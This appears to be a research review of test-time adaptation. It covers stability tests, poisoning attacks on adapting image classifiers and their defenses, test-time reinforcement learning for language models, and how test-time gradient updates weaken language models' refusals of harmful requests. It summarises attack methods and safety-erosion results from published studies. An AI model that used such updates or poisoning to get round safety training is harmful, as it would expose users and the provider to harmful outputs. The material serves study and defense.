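In a test of four methods with averaged teachers, each in ten settings, accuracy fell at least one point below that of the unadapted network in 21 of the 40 cases, compared with 3 of 40 for fixed teachers. With averaged teachers, the network also misclassified more and more of the images it had originally got right, while with fixed teachers that number stayed level. Results for segmentation were similar. On simulated street scenes that changed from day to night 20 times, the overlap score was 58.4 without adaptation, 50.9 with CoTTA and 60.8 with a fixed teacher.

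A fixed teacher can't adapt to new conditions, so the student stays close to the original model. On a single pass through CIFAR-10-C, fixing CoTTA's teacher lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 68.6%. As a compromise, Sójka and colleagues let the teacher adapt during the first pass and then fixed it. This raised CoTTA's accuracy from 35.4% to 45.0% on the repeated ImageNet-C but lowered it from 56.0% to 49.1% on DomainNet images. The best time to fix the teacher thus depends on the data. The best probability for random restoration does too, and for CoTTA it was 10% on CIFAR-10-C and 0.001% on DomainNet.

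### The objection to resets

Sójka and colleagues object that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval suits every stream. A reset also discards what the model has learned about conditions that haven't changed. For a camera that records ten images a second, 1,000 steps with batches of 64 take 1.8 hours, and regaining the best accuracy takes about 21 minutes. In thick fog, a model reset every 1,000 steps would fall back to its unadapted accuracy each time and then need those 21 minutes to recover. Average accuracy over the whole stream hides these drops, but they matter for driving software because an accident is more likely when the model is least accurate.

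However, a reset returns the model to a state that the developer has tested, while a collapsed model that is never reset may stay wrong for the rest of the stream. In Sójka and colleagues' own comparison with batches of 64, RDumb had the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks, at 53.3%, against 50.4% for the best method with a fixed teacher. With batches of 10, the fixed-teacher method led RDumb by 48.8% to 46.2%. A developer could avoid the drops after resets by running two copies of the model and resetting them at different times, so that one makes predictions while the other readapts. This doubles the computation, and neither study tried it.

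### How long a test has to be

At ten images a second, a camera would record about 315 million images in a year. The old benchmark of 750,000 images covers only 21 hours at that rate, and CCC covers less than nine days. On tests this short, a method that adapts slowly can pass where a faster one fails. With β = 0.9999, the original weights still make up 61% of the teacher after 5,000 steps. CoTTA with this setting beat the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions of a stream, but fell well below it when Sójka and colleagues extended the stream to 100 repetitions.

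No finite test can therefore prove that a method will stay stable if its state depends on its entire history. A tester can only show that the method hasn't collapsed so far, and look for a trend. Hoang and colleagues' repeated visits to the same conditions are the best tool for this, because a slowly failing method does a little worse on each visit. If accuracy is still falling at the end, the test was too short. The images should differ between visits to reduce the risk that the model benefits from seeing the same ones again.

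Periodic resets limit the length of stream that a tester must examine. With RDumb, the model's state depends only on the batches since the last reset, which number at most 1,000. A tester can therefore run many separate 1,000-step windows, varying the starting conditions and input order, and look for the worst result. A year of use is a series of such windows, so the test is informative as long as the sample includes the kinds of windows that will occur.

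Stability depends on more than the length of the stream. Small batches caused 13 of the 21 failures with averaged teachers. Some methods that had looked stable also failed when streams were sorted by class, when class proportions were uneven, or when the network changed. A convincing test would include all these conditions, with the settings fixed beforehand and several runs. One method in the RDumb comparison averaged 22.2% on the easiest long streams, with a spread of 18.4 points between runs, so a single run could have shown either success or collapse. The results should include the lowest accuracy in any window, the share of inputs assigned to each class, and the accuracy of both the unadapted network and recomputed statistics.

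No method in these studies has passed a test like that. Resets come closest, but with batches of 10 DomainNet images, the reset method RDumb scored 51.5%, below the unadapted network's 54.7%.

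## Can malicious inputs steer an adapting model?

The streams in the stability tests were difficult but not malicious. If a service adapts to inputs from many users, one user can submit inputs chosen to make it fail for the others. An attacker can fool a fixed model with a slightly altered image, but this doesn't change the model's answers for anyone else. With an adapting model, the attacker can change other users' answers immediately through the normalization statistics of a shared batch, and can affect later inputs through the updated weights.

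### One image in a batch of twenty

In the earlier fog example, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, recomputed statistics turned an activation of 1.5 into 1, a strong value. Say that this activation comes from a user's image. Now suppose that the batch contains 20 images with one value each, and that an attacker submits one of them, with an activation of 11. The other 19, including the user's, still have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The statistics of the whole batch are

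μ = (19 × 1 + 11) / 20 = 1.5

σ² = (19 × (0.25 + 0.5²) + 9.5²) / 20 = 4.99

and the user's activation becomes (1.5 − 1.5)/2.23 = 0. The next layer receives an average value instead of a strong one, although the user's image hasn't changed. A real attack is harder, because it has to shift many features at once using pixels with a limited range of values.

The second route may not need altered images. In the earlier example with two classes and one adjustable shift, entropy minimization pushed the model toward labeling every image A when A images made up 60% of the stream. An attacker could reach that share by adding 25 ordinary A images for every 100 images split evenly between the classes.

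### An attack on the shared batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the distribution invading attack (DIA), which mainly uses the first route. The attacker adds a few malicious images to a batch without changing anyone else's images. The attacker may want the model to give one particular image a chosen wrong label, to make more errors for all users, or to mislabel one image while still labelling the others correctly.

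The researchers attacked six adaptation methods, including Tent and plain recomputed statistics, on moderately corrupted images in batches of 200. In each trial, they picked a target image and a wrong label at random. The table gives the share of trials in which the model assigned that label to the target image, as a range over the six methods.

| Malicious images in a batch of 200 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
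|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | – | – | 58–81% |
| 10 (5%) | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 20 (10%) | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 40 (20%) | 83–93% | 100% | – |

With 5% of the batch malicious, the attack succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials on ImageNet-C but in only about a quarter on CIFAR-10-C. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more batch normalization layers are easier to attack, and a network with 16 such layers resisted better than one with 28. The number of layers can't explain the difference between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, because both used the same architecture. The larger number of classes may matter too.

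The attack also worked for the other two aims. With 10% of each ImageNet-C batch malicious, Tent's error on the untouched images rose from 45.5% to 75.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack could make the model mislabel the target in more than 75% of trials while lowering accuracy on the other images by only about 2 points. Malicious images that look almost unaltered could also work, but the attack needed more of them, about 32 in a batch of 200 for near-certain success on ImageNet-C.

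These results assume an attacker who knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues give the example of a malicious insider but concede that this information may be hard to get in practice. The attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service uses. Updating the weights as well as the statistics protected the model only slightly.

### Damage that outlasts the attack

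An attack on a batch's statistics affects only that batch, unless the method carries the statistics or updated weights into later batches. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) studies damage that lasts. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or outputs, but knows the adaptation method and has data similar to the training set. The attacker aims only to make the model worse for everyone.

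Researchers attacked four methods: TTT, Tent, pseudo-labels with the tolerant loss, and dynamic unsupervised adaptation (DUA), which keeps a running average of the normalization statistics. Ten malicious images lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with DUA from 76.2% to 41.8% on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. Ten were enough partly because DUA gives early images more weight. The weight of each new image starts at about 10% and falls toward 0.5%, so the first ten together determine about 55% of the statistics.

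TTT, which updates the whole feature extractor, was also easy to poison. The network's accuracy on images with heavy glass blur was 61.9% without adaptation and fell to 30.9% after 50 malicious images. Tent was harder to poison. Forty malicious batches of 200 images each lowered its accuracy on heavy fog by 12.5 points.

The damage outlasts the malicious images but isn't permanent. Cong and colleagues fed DUA 500 malicious and 500 harmless images with heavy glass blur, in both orders. Accuracy was 44.4% when the malicious images came last and 66.2% when they came first, compared with 58.1% for the unadapted network. Once each new image has a weight of 0.5%, 500 harmless images reduce the weight of the earlier statistics to about 8%, which probably explains the recovery. The other three methods showed broadly similar trends. Cong and colleagues call recovery inevitable for their attack but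 warn that a temporary loss of accuracy could be enough to cause an accident.

### A less powerful attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier studies overstate the risk. An attacker can't see a cloud service's current weights or other users' images, and normally can't submit all the malicious inputs before adaptation begins, as Cong and colleagues' attacker did. In Su and Li's test, the attacker knows only the original weights, which are often public, and the service's outputs for the attacker's own inputs. The malicious inputs arrive mixed into the normal stream.

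They adapted the two earlier attacks to these rules and designed two new ones. They call Cong and colleagues' attack TePA. One new attack uses inputs that leave the model uncertain among wrong classes, and the other uses inputs that the model confidently misclassifies. The next table gives the error on other users' images for CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. ROID is a newer method that, like CoTTA, averages weights over time.

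| Method | No attack | DIA | TePA | Uncertain inputs | Confidently wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 17.0% | 19.1% |
| Average of seven methods | 18.3% | 20.1% | 21.7% | 36.3% | 35.6% |

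Under these rules, the older attacks raised the average error by only 2 to 3 points, so Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than researchers had believed. Their own attacks doubled that increase. Even so, four of the seven methods had a lower error under every attack than the unadapted network, which had an error of 43.8%. The other three, Tent, EATA and pseudo-labels with the tolerant loss, did worse than the unadapted network under at least one attack. On ImageNet-C, the stronger of the two new attacks raised the average error of four methods from 60.3% to 68.0%, still below the 82.1% error without adaptation.

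Keeping the current weights secret protected the service very little. Su and colleagues' attacker trains a copy of the model to imitate the service's answers. The confidently wrong inputs caused an average error of 42.0% across Tent, EATA and SAR when the attacker used the copy, and 45.5% when it used the true weights. For the uncertain inputs, the two errors were almost equal.

The CIFAR-100-C results show why an attack should be compared with both the unattacked adapting model and the unadapted network. Without any attack, Tent's error was 60.3%, worse than the unadapted network's 46.2%, and one attack lowered it to 33.9%. Compared only with unattacked Tent, that attack would look like an improvement, but the error fell because Tent was already collapsing without it.

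Su and colleagues measured the average error over all users, so their results provide little evidence about an attacker who wants one specific mistake. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) studied that case with a similarly limited attacker in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*. Earlier targeted attacks tend to pull similar images toward the chosen label too, making that label suspiciously common. A service could notice this from its predicted labels alone, much as Lipton and colleagues detect label shift. The new attack is designed to give the chosen label only to images with a certain mark, such as a patch on an object in front of a camera.

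Nguyen and Nguyen report a success rate of around 90%, while the model's other predictions stay close to normal. The attacker doesn't see other users' images or know the adaptation method, but the malicious inputs must be in the same batch as the marked image. Their attack is therefore evidence against the view that only an insider could cause a chosen error.

*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on federated systems, where many separate devices each adapt a model to their own data.

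### Defenses that protect the statistics

The simplest protection is to adapt separately for each user. MEMO resets the model after every image, so an attacker can't affect other users' predictions, but the method is slow. Batches that contain only one user's images would give the same protection, though many users don't have enough images for reliable statistics. Nado and colleagues found that statistics from one batch work almost as well for later batches, which suggests that an operator could compute them from trusted images and keep them fixed until conditions change.

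In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replace the mean in batch normalization with the median. An attacker can move a batch's mean arbitrarily far with a single extreme value, but the median stays within the range of the harmless values as long as these are the majority. In the example with 20 images, the median would remain about 1 even with the attacker's value of 11.

MedBN's protection is incomplete because it still measures spread by averaging squared distances, now from the median. In the example, the standard deviation rises to about 2.3, and the user's activation becomes 0.22, which is better than 0 but far from the correct value of 1. Using a median for the spread as well gave a strong defense in Park and colleagues' tests but substantially reduced accuracy.

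On ImageNet-C with 10% of each batch malicious, MedBN cut the success rate of targeted attacks on recomputed statistics from 97.8% to 0.4%, but it raised the error without an attack from 66.6% to 69.6%. On CIFAR-10-C with 20% malicious, the success rate fell from 83.9% to 19.2%, and the error without an attack rose by only 0.3 points. MedBN helped less when the attacker tried to worsen predictions for everyone and attacked every batch. Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C was then 25.8% with MedBN and 35.7% without it. For comparison, recomputing the statistics gave an error of about 15% when there was no attack.

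Blending in the stored statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did for small batches, is also a defense, because an attacker can't change them. With a weight of 0.6 on the stored mean of 2 and variance of 1, the user's activation in the example becomes −0.12 without the attacker and −0.19 with the attacker. The attack now makes little difference, but both values are far from 1, because the weight on the stored statistics also limits the correction for fog.

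Mixing the statistics reduced accuracy less in real networks than this example suggests. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C dropped only when the weight on the stored statistics exceeded 0.6. Using only the stored statistics in some of the last layers, where the attack had the largest effect, lowered accuracy by about 2 points or less. Together, the two measures lowered the attack's success rate by about 50 points for a standard network when 10% of the batch was malicious. More malicious images could still overcome both defenses. When Park and colleagues tested this combination on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded 32.2% of the time, much more often than against MedBN.

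### Defenses that protect the training signal

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to deliberately altered images by training it on such images before deployment. Wu and colleagues found that it cut the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points on two networks when 8 of 200 images were malicious, and the networks kept their accuracy on corrupted images. With 32 malicious images, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Cong and colleagues also found that adversarial training stopped their attack on TTT, but it lowered the network's accuracy and made each pass over the training data take about 13 times as long. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the network and the adaptation method. Three ways of cleaning the images that take less computation, including JPEG compression, didn't stop the damage.

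To see which parts of existing methods might help, Su and colleagues added them one at a time to plain entropy minimization and measured the error on CIFAR-10-C under their two attacks.

| Parts in use | Uncertain inputs | Confidently wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization only | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| With a confidence threshold | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| With altered copies of each image as well | 20.1% | 24.0% |
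| With an averaged model as well | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| With random restoration of weights as well | 20.3% | 20.4% |

Random restoration gave 50.7% and 29.7% as the only defense, so it helps alone but adds nothing to the other three defenses. A threshold removes uncertain inputs from training but lets through those the model confidently misclassifies. Park and colleagues saw the same weakness with DIA. Malicious images made up 20% of the batch before two published filters removed the uncertain inputs, and at least 15% afterward.

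These parts don't have to reduce accuracy. CoTTA and ROID, which resisted the attacks best, also had the lowest errors on CIFAR-10-C without an attack. ROID had the lowest error on ImageNet-C too, at 53.4%, about 10 points below CoTTA's. But altered copies need extra computation, and CoTTA's resistance may not last. In the stability tests, it collapsed on long streams even without an attack, so an attack that continues for millions of images might succeed where a short one fails. Periodic resets would limit how long poisoned weights last, but an attacker could start again after each one, and resets would not protect a shared batch.

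Koziak and Guo (2026) make several altered copies of each image, each smoothed or filtered to weaken fine malicious patterns (*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*). They discard the copy whose features agree least with the others and pass a weighted average of the remaining predictions to an existing adaptation method. They report better resistance to attacks and competitive accuracy on unattacked images across three datasets, but the method has to process every image several times. The attacker in their tests prepares inputs in advance on a substitute model, so an attacker who designs inputs to survive the smoothing might do better.

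### How large the risk is in practice

Wu, Cong, Su, Nguyen and their colleagues all tested their attacks on benchmark images, and none of the four papers documents an attack on a service in use. Whether such an attack is practical depends partly on traffic. If a service processes 1,000 images a second, an attacker has to send 50 a second, or 4.3 million a day, to supply 5% of every batch. An ordinary upload limit would prevent this unless the attacker controls many accounts. At a clinic that processes 200 X-rays in one batch, ten images would be enough, but few people can submit them, so the likely attacker is the insider that Wu and colleagues describe.

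If a car's model adapts only to that car's own camera, no other users can send it inputs, so an attacker would have to change what the camera sees. This is more like an attack on a fixed model, except that the effects could continue after the car has driven past the altered scene.

Better estimates of the risk would need a simulated service with realistic traffic, in which the attacker knows the defense but not other users' inputs. Researchers would vary the attacker's share of the traffic from well below 1% upward and run the test for millions of images, because a small, sustained attack may do more harm than a large, brief one. They would compare other users' error with the error of the same model when it isn't attacked and of a model that doesn't adapt. They would also count targeted mistakes separately, since a single wrong diagnosis barely changes the average. Operators would have to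 disclose which services adapt and whether they mix users in a batch, because the number of people exposed can't be estimated from an attack's success rate alone.

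## What happens when language models learn at test time?

Test-time training (TTT) began with image classifiers, but researchers now also use it to get better answers from language models. The original method, introduced by Sun and co-authors in 2020, uses the rotation task mentioned earlier. The network predicts an image's class and its angle from the same features, so gradient steps on the angle task also change the features it uses to classify a foggy photograph. This helps if fog disturbs the features for both tasks in a similar way.

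A language model doesn't need a second task. It learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and any text already contains its own next tokens. The loss on a text z that follows a context c is

L = −log p(z | c)

If the model gives the four tokens of a short prompt the probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25, their product is 0.01 and the loss is about 4.6. A gradient step on the prompt raises these probabilities before the model writes its answer. In 2025, Sun and co-authors built this idea into recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. The network's memory is a small model that takes gradient steps as the network reads.

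Akyürek and co-authors trained on worked examples instead, including puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must fill in the missing half of a new pair. A puzzle with three complete pairs can supply three small training problems, each with one pair held out. Because the labels are correct, this setting is easier than test-time adaptation.

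### When the updated weights are discarded

In standard practice, the model returns to its original weights after each answer (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*), so a bad update on one question can't affect the next. Some methods keep the updates, as TTT did in the poisoning attack described earlier.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) also keeps its updates. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model over many passes on all of a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. Despite its name, the method is closer to source-free adaptation than to learning while serving users. Zuo and colleagues leave learning from a stream of new questions to future work.

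### Test-time reinforcement learning step by step

Reinforcement learning increases the probability of outputs that earn a reward. For mathematics, the reward normally comes from comparing the model's final answer with the correct one. TTRL replaces the correct answer with the model's most common answer, a kind of pseudo-label.

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and takes the most common one as the label.
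3. The method keeps 32 of the solutions for training. Each one whose answer matches the label gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. A gradient step makes the rewarded solutions more likely.
5. The updated model goes on to other questions. On the next pass, it writes new solutions to the first question and votes again.

With y for a solution, y* for the majority answer and r for the reward, the update is

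θ ← θ + η ∇ E[r(y, y*)]

The expected reward is the probability that the model gives the majority answer, so each step raises that probability, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 42, and ten samples give 36 five times, 42 three times, and 40 and 48 once each. The majority vote makes 36 the label, so the five wrong solutions that gave 36 get a reward of 1 and the three correct ones get 0. A simplified model might have one adjustable score per answer and start with probabilities equal to these shares. With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises the score for 36 by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lowers the score for 42 by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. After three steps, the probability of 36 has risen from 50% to 73% and that of 42 has fallen from 30% to 14%, so the next vote is even more likely to choose 36.

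### The reported gains

Zuo and colleagues tested TTRL on three sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the accuracy of single answers before and after training. The numbers in the model names give the parameter count in billions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
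| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains in mathematics are large. For the 7-billion-parameter math model, training on one benchmark also improved accuracy on the others, and its accuracy on MATH-500 came close to what the same training achieved with the true answers. The gains on GPQA are small, and in one case accuracy fell.

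Majority voting could provide part of the improvement on AIME without any training. Before training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right on 12.9% of the questions and its majority vote on 37%, about three points below the trained model's 40.2%. On AMC, however, single answers from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model were more than 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote among 16 answers.

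The method also has settings that a user without labels must guess. Two training runs on AIME failed with an unsuitable sampling temperature or batch size. Small, difficult benchmarks needed more passes, so AIME took 80 while MATH-500 took 10. At 64 solutions per question in each pass, 80 passes produce 5,120 solutions per question.

### Why wrong labels can still help

The model improved on AIME even though most of its labels were wrong. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how much its wrong answers vary. If the label is 36 and a solution ends in 40, and both are wrong, the reward of 0 is still correct. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards on AIME were correct. Rewards are always correct when the label is, so they must have been correct about 87% of the time on the 63% of questions with wrong labels.

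But a high share of correct rewards can be misleading, because most of them are zeros. Whenever the majority is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong solution. In the example with ten samples, only the solutions ending in 40 and 48 get the correct reward. When errors are scattered, few solutions match a wrong label, so the wrong update is weak. Updates are stronger on questions the model mostly gets right, and what it learns there may carry over to other questions.

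This may also help explain the results on GPQA. Its questions are multiple choice, so wrong answers can't vary as much as they can on questions with numerical answers.

### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

A majority can be wrong because the model favors a wrong answer, or because a small sample happened to favor one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two cases for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single solution is right, and m the number of solutions, which is odd. The probability that the sampled majority differs from the answer the model truly favors is at most

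exp(−2m (ρ − ½)²)

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample from the model is correct with probability ρ. If ρ is 0.6, the majority answer is wrong about 25% of the time with 11 samples and about 5% with 63. If ρ is 0.4, the same increase in samples raises the error rate from about 75% to 95%. Without outside evidence, the two cases look alike, because in both the model gives one answer about 60% of the time.

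The remedy that Wang, Wang and co-authors propose therefore targets only the unlucky samples, by making more cautious updates on questions where the vote is split. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but it does not guard against a confident majority for a wrong answer.

### Checking answers with code

Correcting a wrong majority requires information from outside the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that majority answers are wrong much more often on harder questions. In their method, a second language model turns each solution into a short program and runs it. A solution gets ω votes instead of one if the program's result matches its answer.

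In the earlier example, suppose that ω is 3 and the check confirms only the three solutions ending in 42. Then 42 gets nine votes against five for 36, and the update moves the model toward the correct answer. If the check also wrongly confirmed three of the five solutions ending in 36, that answer would win by eleven votes to nine.

Checking answers with a program raised accuracy on AIME from 36.4% with plain TTRL to 40.0% for Qwen3-4B, and from 13.3% to 17.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. On MATH-500 the gains were only one or two points, about the size of the variation between runs. The approach works only where a program can check the answer. Liao and colleagues extended it to logic puzzles, but essays and medical opinions can't be checked this way.

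### Correct answers that disappear

Average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse at many individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each question through training. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the questions, and the model learned to solve only 0.7% that it previously could not. It could already solve another 44.5%, and training mainly made it answer those correctly more often.

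The share of MATH-500 questions that got worse depended heavily on the model. It was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already answered most of the questions reliably. On the questions that ended up worse or unsolved for the Llama model, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first but almost never by the last third of training, and such questions rarely recovered. Llama's average accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

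Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no labels, the flip rate. A question's flip rate is the share of recent training steps at which its majority answer changed. It is high while no single answer dominates, and it drops when one does, before average accuracy visibly falls. On MATH-500, the Llama model's samples contained the correct answer 41.1% of the time while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% after it dropped.

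Their repair, TTRL-Guard, monitors every question and changes the training in three ways.

- While the majority answer keeps changing, it reduces the rewards.
- It gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. With ten samples the cutoff is two votes, so the three solutions ending in 42 would get something and the single 40 and 48 nothing.
- If a question was once contested and one answer now dominates, it skips many of the updates.

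For the Llama model, TTRL-Guard cut the share of questions that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with plain TTRL to 29.2%, slightly below the 29.6% of SCOPE, a competing fix. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 45.5%. Much of that gain came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%. That benchmark has 30 questions, and the score is based on four answers to each, so the difference is about ten answers out of 120.

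*CoRE* (2026) describes a method that works without outside checks. It starts from the majority vote but can shift the reward to a smaller group of solutions if they are coherent and confident. This could rescue the three solutions ending in 42, but a small group can also be wrong even when it is coherent and confident.

### Learning or sharpening

Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens abilities the model already has. Sharpening that only made the model repeat its original majority answers could not raise its accuracy above that of the original vote, but Zuo and colleagues found cases where TTRL exceeded that accuracy by a wide margin.

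The two groups used different models, which may explain much of the disagreement. Zuo and colleagues' largest gains came from models without instruction training. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right and 36.3% of the medium ones. After training, it got 71.2% of the easiest ones right, and its average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the original model probably missed many easy questions because it reached the limit before finishing. Learning to finish an answer would help on every question, including those where the original majority answer was wrong, without teaching the model any new mathematics.

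Different groups' results with plain TTRL agree only partly. For Qwen3-4B, Lin and colleagues measured accuracies of 36.7% on AIME 2024, 71.4% on AMC and 89.1% on MATH-500, close to Liao and colleagues' 36.4%, 71.7% and 88.4%. But for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues reached only 52.1%, while Zuo and colleagues had reported 61.6%. Lin and colleagues' most striking evidence of damage comes from this model, and their less successful run may have damaged more questions than a better one would have.

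### Questions with several right answers

Majority voting assumes that a question has one correct answer. If four answers are valid and ten samples contain them five, three, one and one times, TTRL rewards the first and trains the model away from the other three. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MS-TTRL* on tasks such as finding all the three-dimensional structures that fit the evidence. Qwen3-8B with TTRL found on average only 9.1% of the valid structures per problem. Accuracy can't reveal this failure, which resembles single-class collapse in image models. In several of these tests, TTRL's accuracy was nearly perfect because the model kept giving one valid answer.

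In their repair, the same model checks each distinct answer several times by reasoning backward from it to the conditions of the problem. The share of checks that an answer passes determines whether it counts as correct, and rare correct answers get larger rewards. For an answer that appears n times among G samples, the reward is

λ + (1 − λ) G/n

With G = 10 and λ = 0.5, an answer that appears once gets 5.5 and one that appears five times gets 1.5. On the structure task, this raised the share of valid answers found to 57.1%, slightly more than training with true labels (54.5%). On MACE-Math, a benchmark of math problems with several solutions, it raised the share for a smaller model from 34.4% to 44.3%. But the same model did better without test-time training, and training with true labels reached 68.2%.

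### Test-time updates erode safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and test-time training changes the weights those refusals depend on. Antonelli and colleagues measured the effect on seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each model on a user's request for one to ten gradient steps, generated ten answers to it, and then restored the original weights. The updates used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and, for each large matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it.

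The test used 50 harmful requests. Another language model judged the answers, and a further check removed meaningless output that the judge might have counted as harmful. On average, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten tries rose from 4% to 17%. The training data contained only the text of the request, which in this test was itself harmful, and no harmful answers.

The 17% is an average of each model's worst result across the different numbers of steps. When every model was trained for the same number of steps, the average was 12.9% after one step and 5.7% after ten. The average may have been lower after ten steps because long training on one short text produces broken output, which counted as safe in the study.

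The effect was largest in some of the smaller models. The share rose from 2% to 38% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2% to 22% for Llama 3 8B, but fell from 10% to 8% for Gemma 7B. The two largest models changed little: Llama 3 70B went from 4% to 8%, a difference of two requests, and Qwen3 32B stayed at 2%. Antonelli and colleagues did not tune the settings for these two, so better settings might affect them more. They also tried two models through a commercial fine-tuning service, one of them with 120 billion parameters, and found no harmful answers after five or ten steps on the request alone.

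One possible explanation is that the updates make a model more willing to answer in general. After two steps, Llama 3 8B refused 10.2% of a set of harmless requests, down from 30.0%. But Qwen2.5 7B, whose safety fell the most, refused slightly more harmless requests after one step, so this can't be the whole explanation.

If an attacker supplies the data for the updates, the damage is far greater, and it extends to the largest models.

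Antonelli and colleagues reset the weights after every answer, so their figures don't include damage that could build up in a method that keeps its updates, such as TTRL. Safety tests run before an update may also miss the risk. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers deliberately made fragile. Its safety scores were high until a single gradient step on harmless data lowered them, and they were still well below the original level after hundreds more steps. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, though the ordinary models in Antonelli and colleagues' study had much smaller drops.

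### Defenses

A provider that lets customers adapt a model could check each update before the model answers. Antonelli and colleagues propose keeping a private list of 100 harmful questions with the beginnings of harmful answers. The provider measures the model's perplexity on those answers before and after the update. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a drop means that the harmful answers have become more likely. The provider then computes

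d = (mean drop in perplexity) / (standard deviation of the drops)

and blocks the update if d exceeds a threshold set for that model. If the drops average 3 with a standard deviation of 4, d is 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.56 for Llama 3 8B but below the 0.91 for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

In tests on four models, the check caught every malicious update and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. An attacker who knows or guesses the private list could probably evade the check. The tests covered only updates on supplied examples, so they don't show whether the check would catch the milder damage from training on the request alone.

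Another option is to limit the update itself. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) estimate the safety risk continuously during fine-tuning and restrict the updates when it rises. This preserved refusals in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters while keeping the models useful. They tested the method on ordinary fine-tuning before deployment, though, and adapting to a single prompt in a few steps would leave much less time to estimate the risk.

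In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) make a model's answers safer at test time by optimizing the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, without changing the weights. The method adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates answers, and uses a commercial moderation service to score each answer for harm. It then moves the embeddings in the direction that lowered the score. On five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, this removed nearly all the answers that the service had flagged, usually within two steps. Answers that were already safe stayed substantively the same.

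The same service both guides the method and grades the result, so harm that the service misses would not show up in the guidance or the grades. Each step also requires generating several complete answers, which slows the response. But no changed weights remain afterward to affect the next user.

According to Antonelli and colleagues, no provider offered a dedicated test-time training service in May 2026, and researchers were using ordinary fine-tuning services instead. The evidence on gains and safety therefore comes from benchmark experiments, mostly on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

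## Can a model that changes itself in use be tested and approved?

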